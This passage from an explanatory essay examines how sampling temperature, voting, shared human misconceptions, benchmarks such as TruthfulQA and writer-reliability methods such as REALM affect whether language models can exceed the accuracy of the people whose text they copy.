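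But a large share of the mistakes are not random. CSSLab notes that if weak players simply mixed good moves with random blunders, there would be no 1100-rated style for a model to learn. In fact, the model trained on these players predicts more than half of their moves and is much worse at predicting those of 1900-rated players. When someone makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving their queen undefended, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time. In those positions the blunder is the model's most likely move, so always choosing the most likely move would repeat it.

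### The likeliest next word and the likeliest answer

So far, each answer has been a single choice. But a language model writes an answer one token at a time, and temperature normally applies to each token separately. Choosing the most likely token at every step doesn't always produce the most likely answer.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is seven, and a model has learned these probabilities for complete answers:

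- "Seven": 0.4
- "About five": 0.2
- "About six": 0.2
- "About nine": 0.2

The right answer is twice as likely as any other. But the first word is "About" with probability 0.6, so a model that always takes the most likely next word starts with "About" and gets the answer wrong. Lowering the temperature makes the model less accurate here. At T = 0.5, the chance of the right answer, "Seven", falls from 40% to 0.4²/(0.4² + 0.6²) = 31%, and it approaches zero as T does. Proposition 2 holds only if the temperature applies to complete answers.

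Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two ways of lowering the temperature differ in general. Let α = 1/T. Lowering the temperature token by token adds up the probabilities of all continuations of a token, then raises the total to the power α. Lowering it for complete answers raises each answer's probability to the power α first, then adds them up. With α = 2, the second method gives "Seven" a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the answers beginning with "About" a combined weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so the model outputs "Seven" 57% of the time. Karan and Du call the result the power distribution. It favours tokens that lead to a few very likely answers over tokens that lead to many unlikely ones.

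Sampling exactly from the power distribution is impractical because it requires adding up the probabilities of every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it by having the model write a draft, then repeatedly return to a random point and rewrite everything after it. After each rewrite, the method compares the old and new versions using the model's own probabilities and tends to keep the more likely one. The whole process generates roughly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, with α = 4 for power sampling.

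| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

The last column shows models trained further with reinforcement learning, which relies on an outside signal because it rewards correct answers. Power sampling needs no such signal, and its scores were close to or higher than those from reinforcement learning. But lowering the temperature alone gave most of power sampling's gain over ordinary sampling. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the lower temperature accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points.

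Later work has made this kind of sharpening faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports a more than tenfold speedup with similar accuracy. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trains a model to imitate its own sharpened distribution. Before this training, searching over sixteen candidates raised the model's score by 12.4 points. After it, the model gained 11.6 points with a single answer. Because a model can learn to give sharpened answers directly, a developer can no longer assume that sampling at temperature 1 faithfully copies what people wrote.

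There is some doubt about why these methods work. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that with realistic amounts of computing, the existing methods don't come close to the power distribution and only search for text to which the model assigns high probability. A simpler search did about as well. It generated 16 answers in parallel at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, replaced them all with copies of the four most likely so far. With Qwen2.5-7B, this search scored 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for a more elaborate power sampler and 63.1% for low temperature alone.

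Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution much more closely. This raised the MATH500 score of the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B to 78.4%, compared with 75.4% at low temperature. On Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, the training scored 43.6%, below the elaborate sampler's 46.6%. The version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning began to give uselessly short answers.

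Long answers are nearly always improbable because each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than one. A careful solution of 200 tokens, each 95% likely, has a probability of about 0.00004. A hasty reply of 20 tokens, each only 70% likely, has a probability of about 0.0008, more than 20 times higher. The most likely text can therefore differ from what most writers think.

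### Voting on final answers

Different wordings of the same answer cause a related problem. Suppose the model in the earlier example still gives "Seven" a probability of 0.4, but the other three answers are "Eight", "About eight" and "Probably eight", at 0.2 each. "Seven" is still the most likely text, even though the three answers that mean eight have a combined probability of 0.6. A vote among the writers should count those three wordings together.

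Self-consistency is a method for finding a model's most likely answer. The model answers the same question several times, usually with written reasoning, at a temperature high enough for the attempts to differ. A program then extracts the final answer from each attempt and returns the most common one, regardless of how long the reasoning was or how the model phrased it. Abreu and colleagues cite two earlier papers that found improvements from majority voting over a model's outputs.

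Condorcet's arithmetic applies well to this method because repeated samples from the same model are independent draws from its distribution. In the running example, the most common answer among eleven samples from a faithful copy would be right about 95% of the time. The program must check whether two answers agree, which is easy for a number or a multiple-choice letter but hard for an essay.

Self-consistency also removes random errors that the model adds, such as a slip in one step of a long calculation, so a higher score doesn't prove that the model has corrected errors made by the people who wrote its training text. The sharpening results don't prove this either, because they compare a model only with itself at different settings, not with those writers. Outside chess, Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia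 passages, but they didn't compare those scores with the writers' accuracy.

Taking more samples makes the vote more likely to settle on the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Sharpening has the same limit. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Talwar and colleagues found that low temperature raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy only from 28.6% to 31.4%, while the instruction-tuned version's accuracy fell from 35.9% to 35.1%. They conclude that sharpening helps only when the model's original distribution already favours the right answer. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors this way in their chess models is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

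## Why errors that many writers share survive

Voting corrects an error only when the right answer is more common than any wrong one. Suppose we add to the running example a question that most people get wrong. The right answer is again A, but only 30% of writers give it. A popular misconception leads 60% to answer B, and C and D get 5% each. Lowering the temperature makes a faithful copy less accurate on this question.

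| Temperature | Says A (right) | Says B (the misconception) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 27% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 79% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 94% |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 100% |

Asking the model repeatedly has the same effect. If someone takes eleven samples and keeps the most common answer, that answer will be A only about 14% of the time, which is worse than taking a single sample.

Whether voting is worthwhile over a whole test depends on how many of the questions are like this one. If a share q of them are misconceptions and the rest are like the original example, the expected scores are

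- faithful sampling: 0.6(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.6 − 0.3q
- voting: 1 × (1 − q) + 0 × q = 1 − q.

Voting does better when 0.4 > 0.7q, that is, when misconceptions make up less than 4/7 of the test. If they make up 10%, voting raises the score from 57% to 90%. The remaining errors are all misconceptions, and the model repeats them every time, so a user can't spot them by asking again.

The break-even point is lower when writers are good at the ordinary questions. If they get 90% of those right, voting can add only 10 points there but still loses 30 on each misconception, so it improves accuracy only while misconceptions make up less than 25% of the test. A moderate temperature is safer than voting. With the original mix of answers, T = 0.5 beats faithful sampling until misconceptions reach about 73% of the test, because it gains 27 of the possible 40 points on ordinary questions and loses only 10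 of the possible 30 on misconceptions.

A shared error changes the outcome of a vote only if it is the most common answer. If 45% of writers give the correct answer, A, and 40% give the same wrong answer, B, the most likely answer is still correct.

### Averaging numbers

Averages are less forgiving, because any bias that the writers share goes straight into the result. Suppose n writers estimate a quantity, and each one's error is a common bias b plus a part that varies from writer to writer with variance s². Let r be the correlation between the varying parts of any two writers' errors. To get the variance of the average, add up n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of r s², then divide by n²:

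[n s² + n(n − 1) r s²] / n² = r s² + (1 − r) s²/n.

Adding the squared bias gives

expected squared error of the average = b² + r s² + (1 − r) s²/n.

Only the last term shrinks as more writers join. The correlation r covers influences that push people's answers the same way on a given question, but in different directions on different questions. For example, people who read the same newspaper may all overestimate one town's population and underestimate another's. These errors look like noise across many towns, but the readers share the error on any one town, just as they share b.

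In the earlier example of a town of 500,000, an outdated figure lowered everyone's estimate by 40,000. If the rest of each person's error has a standard deviation of 30,000, the average has the following typical error (the square root of its expected squared error):

| Writers averaged | No bias, r = 0 | No bias, r = 0.2 | Bias of 40,000, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
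| 10 | 9,500 | 15,900 | 43,000 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 13,700 | 42,300 |
| No limit | 0 | 13,400 | 42,200 |

Even without bias, if the correlation between writers' errors is 0.2, a crowd of any size is no more accurate than five independent writers. In general, a correlation of r limits the crowd to the accuracy of 1/r independent writers.

The formula applies if someone samples many numbers from a model and averages them. A language model at low temperature gives the most common number, which can be more or less accurate than the average. If many people copy the outdated figure exactly and everyone else makes their own estimate, the outdated figure will be the most common answer, even if most of the other estimates are closer to the truth.

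### A test made of misconceptions

The best-known attempt to measure this in language models is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common false beliefs, such as what happens if you smash a mirror or whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Lin, Hilton and Evans call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has high probability under the distribution of the model's training text.

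To choose the questions, Lin and colleagues first wrote some that they expected certain people to get wrong and tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They discarded those that the model consistently got right over several random samples, which left 437. They then used this experience to write 380 more without testing them on the model.

An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" counted as true. Lin and colleagues therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative. The models generated their answers by taking the most likely token at each step.

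| | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37% | 14% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 32% | 19% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 24% | 19% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20% | 18% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, with a prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58% | 21% |
| Human participant | 94% | 87% |

Larger models usually do better on language tests, but here they gave fewer true answers. Lin and colleagues' main explanation is that a larger model fits its training text more closely. A closer fit reduces mistakes that come from failing to learn something, such as bad arithmetic, but it also makes the model more likely to repeat popular falsehoods. Asked about the mirror, the smallest GPT-3 described what a mirror is, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

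Lin and colleagues had picked many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, so they checked whether odd wording was to blame. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better than smaller ones on these versions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the results. Larger models also did worse on the original questions in GPT-Neo/J, a separate family that was not used to choose them.

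The selection did exaggerate the decline. On the 380 untested questions, the average truth score (roughly the probability that an answer is true) was 0.38 for the smallest GPT-3, 0.26 for the 6.7-billion version and 0.28 for the largest. The largest was therefore no longer the worst. Much of the decline also comes from small models giving uninformative answers more often. The smallest gave an informative answer 73% of the time and the largest 98%, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly with size. Similarly, the prompt that encouraged truthfulness worked mainly by making GPT-3's answers less committal.

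The test is weaker evidence about the accuracy cap than its human score suggests. The 94% comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. This person was not one of the writers the model copied, and nobody counted how often those writers give each answer to these questions. So the results are good evidence that models repeat popular falsehoods, but they don't show whether GPT-3 was more or less accurate than the people it copied.

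### How newer models do on it

The decline with size did not last. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues report that several models released soon after GPT-3 improved with size at the top end, though very slowly. Extending the trend in a straight line for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned with human preferences, would have put a model with 10²⁰ parameters at only 48% on the multiple-choice version, though they expected faster progress in practice. By January 2025, when Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) revised the test in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often scored highest. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) say in *Judging by the Cover* that current models approach the human score on the revised version, which asks them to choose between one true and one false answer.

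Writing an answer remains harder for at least some models. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested a model on all 817 questions with most-likely-token decoding, and 61% of its answers were both true and informative. The best model in 2021 scored 21% and the human participant scored 87%, but the comparison is rough because the scoring may differ.

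In the same study, a temperature of 0.3 added 2 points on a sample of 100 questions. The misconception example gives reason to expect a small gain, since a little randomness lets the model sometimes choose the less popular right answer. But a difference of two questions in a hundred could easily be luck. Only having the model criticise its own answers produced a statistically significant gain on the full set, and that gain was just 3 points.

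Despite this, imitation may still copy misconceptions. Newer models are also trained on human preferences and other signals. Their training text contains corrections as well as errors, and Lin and colleagues took some of their true answers from Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions. The questions have also been public since 2021. In the *Controlled Study*, training on data that overlapped with the test raised scores by 7.5 points, while training on other data raised them by 1.

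Critics have also questioned whether the multiple-choice versions measure knowledge of the truth at all. Alex Turner's *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025, written as TurnTrout) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. In response, Evans and colleagues released the two-answer version, where a model can't succeed by picking the odd one out.

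Namjoo and colleagues found that surface features of the answers in the new version still help predict which ones are true. Their classifier uses only six of these features, including an answer's length and how many negations and hedging words it contains. Without the question, it identifies true answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The number of negations matters most, since removing that feature cuts the accuracy to 62.5%.

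Namjoo and colleagues then had a large language model write 131 new pairs of answers with these cues reversed, so that the false answers had more negations and hedges. A second model and then a person checked which answers were true. They trained nine classifiers, built on existing language models, to tell true answers from false ones. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B got only 27% of the reversed pairs right when trained on the full TruthfulQA, and 45% when trained on a subset of 476 questions with weaker surface cues. Five of the nine classifiers improved by a statistically significant amount when trained on the subset.

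This is a serious problem for anyone who trains on the test, but it is less clear how much it inflates an ordinary model's score. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that true answers to questions about misconceptions often contain a "no" or "not". They also cite a small language model that reached 83% after training on the answers alone, but such a model might recognise some of the statements as true. *HalluLens* (2025), another benchmark of false statements by models, notes that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or out of date. The two outside researchers who checked TruthfulQA disagreed with it on 6–7% of the questions they saw.

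People share predictable errors in reasoning as well as false beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an experiment on anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The numbers varied from person to person, so averaging over the whole group would cancel much of the effect. But suppose a model has learned to imitate these people and the prompt contains a high number. The model should then copy the people who had high numbers, and they tended to bid too much. Taking more samples would preserve the error, even though it looked random across the original group.

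TruthfulQA doesn't test for biases like this. The chess blunders that the Maia models reproduce are a closer example.

### Rodriguez Dominguez's error floor

Rodriguez Dominguez argues that some error must remain however large the model is and however much data it has. The central theorem rests on three main assumptions:

1. Everything the model learns about the truth comes through human signals, such as answers or ratings.
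2. With enough data, training finds the best possible fit to those signals.
3. The best fit to the human signals is worse than the best possible model by at least some amount γ > 0, when measured against the truth.

Under these assumptions, the trained model's error stays at least γ above the lowest achievable error. By the second assumption, the model ends up at the best fit to the human answers, and by the third, that fit is worse than the best model by γ. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. The full proof also needs some technical conditions to ensure that the limit is well behaved.

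That assumption fails when human error is purely random. If people's estimates of a number are the truth plus noise that averages zero, the model that minimises squared error learns their average, which is the truth, so γ is zero. In the original running example, γ depends on how the model answers. Its error rate is 40% if it samples answers in the proportions people give them, and zero if it always gives the most likely one. With unlimited data, zero-mean noise adds nothing to the floor under squared error, although Rodriguez Dominguez counts noise as part of it. Real networks have limited data, and a later section covers the dispute over how much of its noise they learn.

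Errors that many writers share set a floor on a model's error. For a model that votes, the floor is the share of questions on which a misconception is the most common answer. For one that averages numbers, it is the square of the shared error, which more data can't reduce. But a model at the floor can still be far more accurate than its writers. In the test with 10% misconceptions, the floor under voting is a 10% error rate, while the writers are wrong 43% of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a model can be no more accurate than the writers it copies.

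A related theorem in the paper, about training on human ratings, is too strong. According to the theorem, if people's bias differs at all from one response to another, a model that maximises their ratings must end up with a worse response. Suppose the right answer has a true value of 1 and the wrong one 0, and people overrate the right answer by 0.5 and the wrong one by 0.2. The ratings are then 1.5 and 0.2, so the model still picks the right answer even though the bias differs.

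### What information theory rules out

Rodriguez Dominguez also derives a floor from the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. If the truth Y affects a model Θ only through human signals S, then

I(Y; Θ) ≤ I(Y; S),

where I is mutual information, the average amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. No training method or model size can extract more information about the truth than the human signals contain. Reaching a given level of accuracy takes a certain minimum of information, so if the signals carry less than that, some error must remain.

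This limit is sound, but S has to include all the human signals together. If the four options in the running example are equally likely to be right beforehand, identifying the right one takes 2 bits of information. One writer's answer supplies about 0.4 bits, but answers from many independent writers supply nearly the full 2 bits. This is why a vote can be right almost every time when each voter is right only 60% of the time. The inequality limits a model to the information in the whole crowd's answers, which is a much weaker restriction than the accuracy cap.

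### The experiments on the floor

The paper's experiments on real human preferences give the theory little support. Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small models on 1,000 pairs where people had marked the better response, then tested them on 300 other pairs. With human labels alone, the models agreed with people 39.9%, 43.3% and 44.1% of the time. Mixing in a score from another language model changed these rates to 45.8%, 44.0% and 46.5%.

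All of these scores are below the 50% that guessing would achieve. The weakest model scored 39.9%, so reversing its every choice would make it 60.1% accurate. Missing information can't explain this, because a model that learned nothing from the labels should score about 50%. With 300 test pairs, 39.9% is also too low to be bad luck. One possible cause is a reversed sign in the scoring, and another is that the models learned some feature that predicted the wrong choice in the test pairs.

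When Rodriguez Dominguez flipped 40% of the training labels, the weakest model's accuracy fell only from 39.9% to 38.9%, which suggests that it had learned little from the labels. One model's accuracy rose from 34.9% with 2,000 training pairs to 45.7% with 16,000, and at 8,000 pairs all three models did slightly better on human labels alone than with the added score. The models' errors therefore don't appear to have reached a minimum. The test labels also came from people, so the experiment measured agreement with human preferences rather than how close the answers were to the truth.

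In a synthetic task where the truth was known, accuracy was 49.3% with purely human-style signals and 51.0% without them, both close to guessing. A later section discusses the paper's other experiments, which add signals that directly show whether an answer is correct.

### When two worlds produce the same answers

A stronger part of the paper concerns non-identifiability, meaning that the data can't determine which of several possibilities is true. In the misconception question, for example, suppose 30% of people say A, 60% say B, and 5% say each of C and D. These answers could come from a world where A is true and B is a popular misconception, or from one where B is true and the 30% who say A share a less popular mistake.

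A model trained on these answers would be identical in both worlds, with the same loss and the same answers at any temperature. If it answers B, it is right in only one of them. More data would only make its estimates of the same percentages more precise.

Rodriguez Dominguez proves that when two possible truths would produce the same human signals, and the first is correct with probability p, no method can have an error rate below the smaller of p and 1 − p. If the more popular answer is right in 80% of cases with the same signals, the best policy is to always choose it and be wrong 20% of the time. If the two possibilities are equally likely, no policy beats a coin toss.

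Real data may be less ambiguous. The people who say B might do badly on related questions, or the people who say A might give better reasons. The next section looks at how a model could use such clues. But the two worlds can also match in these respects, and then only evidence from outside the human answers can resolve the ambiguity.

### Telling mistakes from goals

Working out what people want raises the same difficulty. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete record of what a person would do in every possible situation. Even then, he thinks nobody knows in general how to get from the record to a reasonable account of the person's goals. Someone who keeps missing the gym might not want to exercise, or might want to and lack willpower.

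Christiano writes that a perfectly accurate model of a person's behaviour would take us "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To do better than the person, the model needs a way to tell which behaviour is a mistake. Predicting behaviour more accurately can't provide this, because the mistakes are part of the behaviour being predicted. Existing methods usually assume that people act randomly but tend to favour better options. Christiano accepts that such assumptions work well enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

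Armstrong and Mindermann prove a version of this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's irrationality. Observing someone reveals only the combined result, p(R). Every possible reward function fits every possible pattern of behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, the same behaviour could come from

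- someone who wants exactly what they do and acts on it perfectly
- someone who wants nothing and acts that way regardless
- someone who wants the opposite and always picks the worst available option.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanation won't be the right one, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The three explanations above need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, while a realistic account has to specify human biases in detail, such as why anchoring is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing both the reward and the planner also gives the same behaviour with a description of almost the same length, so choosing the simplest explanation doesn't distinguish a person's goals from their opposites.

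The result depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since an artificial one could make any explanation short. The claim that realistic accounts are more complex is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments. They conclude that observation alone isn't enough, and that a system also needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational behaviour. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they presumably share some of these assumptions.

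Pooling answers by voting works only when the right answer is the most common one, and pooling by averaging works only when errors cancel. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a method that treats people as rational apart from random noise goes wrong when they repeat the same mistake. Voting goes wrong in much the same way when most voters share a misconception.

If a system is used only for prediction, it doesn't matter which explanation is correct. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the situation to two scientific theories that make identical predictions, so no data could change their relative probability. But a system that acts on someone's supposed goals will do very different things depending on whether it thinks they want something or its opposite.

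Facts are often easier to settle than goals. Someone can count a town's population or test whether coughing stops a heart attack, but it is less clear what measurement would reveal a person's true goals. Christiano suspects that progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question of what those goals are was not well defined than to answer it.

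## Selecting and combining what different writers know

The proof of the accuracy cap assumes that every writer is equally likely to answer every question. But people write more about what they know, and this can make a faithful copy more accurate than any of its writers, even at temperature 1.

Suppose a doctor and a lawyer write all the text about medicine and law. Each is right 90% of the time on their own subject and 40% of the time on the other's, so each would score 65% on a test that covers both equally. The doctor writes 80% of the text about medicine, and the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law. On a medical question, a faithful copy gives the doctor's answer with probability 0.8 and the lawyer's with probability 0.2, so its accuracy is

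0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80.

The same is true of legal questions, so the copy scores 80% on the whole test, 15 points more than either writer.

The model can learn to favor the experts' answers without labels showing who the experts are. Its loss is lowest when its probabilities match the answers that appear with each question, and the experts write most of those answers. On any one question, the model's score is a weighted average of the writers' scores, so it can't beat the best writer on that question. In this example it could score at most 90%, if each specialist wrote everything about their own subject. It beats both writers overall because the doctor is better on one half of the test and the lawyer on the other.

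Specialists can also correct errors that most people share, which a vote with equal weights would keep. In the misconception question from the previous section, 30% of people correctly answer A and 60% answer B. Suppose specialists answer A 95% of the time and B 5%. If they write more than a quarter of the text on this question, A is the most common answer in the data, even though most people believe B.

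### When the better writer writes more

Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection, and their Theorem 2.1 gives a condition for it with two writers, a and b. Let r(a, x) be writer a's expected score on question x, and let g(a|x) be the share of the answers to x in the data that came from writer a. A faithful copy can beat both writers only if

E[(r(a, x) − r(b, x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where the average is over the test questions. A question adds to this average if the writer who is better at it also wrote more of the answers to it.

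The proof starts from the copy's score on a question, which is g(a|x) · r(a, x) + g(b|x) · r(b, x), where the two shares add up to 1. The copy's lead over writer a is therefore g(b|x) · (r(b, x) − r(a, x)), and its lead over writer b is g(a|x) · (r(a, x) − r(b, x)). If the copy beats both writers, both average leads are positive, and so is their sum, which is the expression in the theorem.

For the doctor and the lawyer, the expression is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 on both subjects, so the condition holds. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because two leads can have a positive sum even if one of them is negative. Suppose the doctor is right 90% of the time and the lawyer 40% of the time on both subjects, and the doctor writes 80% of everything. The expression is again 0.3 and the copy again scores 80%, but the doctor now scores 90%. Under faithful sampling, a copy can beat both writers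 only if each is better than the other at something.

Abreu and colleagues tested selection with the simulated writers described earlier. They split about 54,500 fictional facts into 5,000 clusters of related facts. Each writer knew an average of only 1% or 10% of the facts, and was more accurate on some clusters than others. A setting called α controlled how closely writers kept to their expertise. When a fact came up, a writer with accuracy s on its cluster wrote it down with probability

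αs + (1 − α).

At α = 1, someone who knew nothing about a cluster never wrote about it. At α = 0.8, the lowest value in the experiment, that person wrote down one in five of the facts that came up, and got them all wrong.

GPT-2 became more accurate as α rose. With enough writers, its accuracy was nearly perfect, even when each writer knew only 1% of the facts. Abreu and colleagues present selection as a remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share, but the experiment doesn't seem to test this, because the false facts apparently differed from writer to writer, as in the earlier experiment. Taking the most likely answer would have removed many of them even without selection.

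### When the wrong people write most

Selection lowers the copy's accuracy if people mostly write about things they don't understand. If the lawyer wrote 80% of the text about medicine and the doctor wrote 80% of the text about law, the copy would score 50%, worse than either of them.

Cunningham expects a model to answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist, but also questions about astrology like an astrologer. He suspects that on conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience, the people who talk the most are often the least accurate. When he asked GPT-4 about Virgos in October 2023, it listed their supposed traits as if they were facts.

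A model that copies experts faithfully can be more accurate than any of them if each writes more than an equal share of the text on their own subject, even if that is less than half of it. Suppose there are ten subjects and ten specialists, each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 40% on the rest. Each specialist would average 45% across the ten subjects, and the model would beat them all if each wrote more than 10% of the text on their own subject.

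### Prompts as clues to skill

The quality of a prompt, like its topic, is a clue to who is likely to answer it. Suppose half of the programmers in the training data are careful and half are careless. Careful programmers leave an error in 10% of the programs they start and continue them correctly 90% of the time. For careless programmers, the figures are 50% and 40%.

If a prompt contains an error, the chance that a careless programmer wrote it is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. A faithful copy will therefore continue correctly only 48% of the time after a prompt with an error, compared with 72% after a prompt without one. Its average over all the prompts in the data is still 65%, the same as the average programmer's, but someone who always gives it clean prompts will get correct continuations 72% of the time.

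Tests on code fit this pattern. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked models to complete code after changing an operator in a way that could cause a bug in the finished program. One such change cut the pass rate of CodeGen-2B-mono, a small code model, by more than half. Some of the drop may have occurred because the task was harder, since a correct program now had to work around the flaw.

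*A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023) found that a model with 2 billion parameters was 7 to 200 times as likely to make a certain type of error if the prompt contained the same type. But only 26% of the cases where it used an undefined name followed a prompt that also used one. The model may also be repeating patterns from the prompt, which would produce the same correlation without any estimate of the programmer's skill.

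Models also reproduce particular human mistakes. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Zhang, Li and Liu (2025) had seven models complete code at points where programmers had once introduced a bug. The models wrote the correct code about as often as buggy code, and 44% of their bugs were identical to the original ones. They may have memorised some of these from their training data.

How often buggy and fixed code appear in the training data doesn't fully explain which one models write. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) reports that code models had seen fewer bugs than fixes overall, yet they generated the buggy version more often, even when they had seen the fix more. One measure of the models' probabilities, based on the least likely token in each version, consistently favoured the fix. A faithful copy would have produced the more common version, so these models either learned something other than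 the frequencies or didn't sample from them faithfully.

### A measure of skill inside a chess model

Chess gives better evidence that models estimate skill, because researchers can look for the estimate inside the model and change it. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small models to predict the next character in the records of 16 million Lichess games. The records didn't include the players' ratings.

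Karvonen then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, to tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model, compared with 69.3% on an untrained model of the same size.

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Karvonen also changed the model's activations directly. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak players, and used the difference as a "skill vector". He added this vector to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model played 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest setting. In a separate set of games, play began after 20 random moves.

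| Larger model's win rate | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Karvonen suggests that the random opening made the model play as if the players were weak. Adding the skill vector recovered about half of the lost wins, so the model could play better in those positions than it did by default. The remaining loss may come from the positions themselves, which look unlike anything in the training games. The vector helped little after a normal opening, perhaps because the average player in the data, rated 1690, was already stronger than the model.

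Developers can also state the skill level outright. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a chess model whose training games begin with both players' ratings. Allie represents a rating as a blend of a "weak" and a "strong" token, in proportions that depend on where the rating lies between 500 and 3000, so a rating of 1750 is an equal blend.

### Estimating how reliable each writer is

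Some datasets record who gave each answer. This makes it possible to estimate how reliable the writers are, even if nobody knows the right answers. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a well-known method for this in 1979, which Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, use as a point of comparison. It works like this:

1. Guess the right answer to each question, for example by majority vote.
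2. Treat these guesses as correct and draw up a table for each writer, called a confusion matrix, of how often they give each answer when a particular answer is right.
3. Use the tables to calculate a new probability for each possible answer to each question. This is proportional to how common that answer is overall, multiplied by the chance that each writer would have said what they did if it were right.
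4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each possible answer in proportion to its probability, until the numbers settle.

For example, suppose one writer says yes to a question and two others say no. If the method has estimated that the first is right 90% of the time and the others 60%, and yes and no are equally common, the odds in favour of yes are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4.

So yes has a probability of 80%, even though it lost the vote.

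The method identifies the first writer as the best from how often the writers agree. If their errors are independent, the first writer agrees with each of the others on 58% of questions, while the two weaker writers agree with each other on only 52%. Such patterns could help separate a misconception from the truth, since people who believe the misconception may also do badly on related questions.

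But the method can make shared errors worse. If the two weaker writers take all their answers from the same outdated book, they will always agree and so win every vote. The method would then rate both as perfect and the best writer as poor. With yes-or-no questions, the data also fit equally well if every answer the method treats as correct is reversed and each writer's accuracy is swapped with their error rate. Starting from a majority vote in effect assumes that most writers do better than chance.

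### REALM

Dawid and Skene's method needs several answers to each question, and many training sets have only one. Ghiasvand and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the writers' reliability while they fine-tune the model. They treat each writer as a noisy expert, like the one in the running example. With K possible answers, the probability that writer i gives answer y is

βᵢ · p(y) + (1 − βᵢ)/K,

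where p(y) is the model's own probability for y and βᵢ is the writer's estimated expertise. Training adjusts the model and all the βᵢ together, to make the answers in the data as likely as possible.

This reduces the influence of unreliable writers. Suppose there are four options, and the model raises its probability for a writer's answer from 0 to 1. If the writer's β is 0.9, the loss falls by 3.6. If β is 0.02, it falls by only 0.08, so training pushes the model only weakly toward that writer's answers. One answer per question can be enough because the model learns from many similar questions, and a writer whose answers don't fit what it has learned gets a lower β.

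Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on four sets of texts that real people had labelled, for example as containing a personal attack or not. For each set, they kept only the people who agreed most and least often with the reference labels. The table shows the accuracy of a 250-million-parameter model when each text could have several labels.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning on all labels | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | REALM |
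|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
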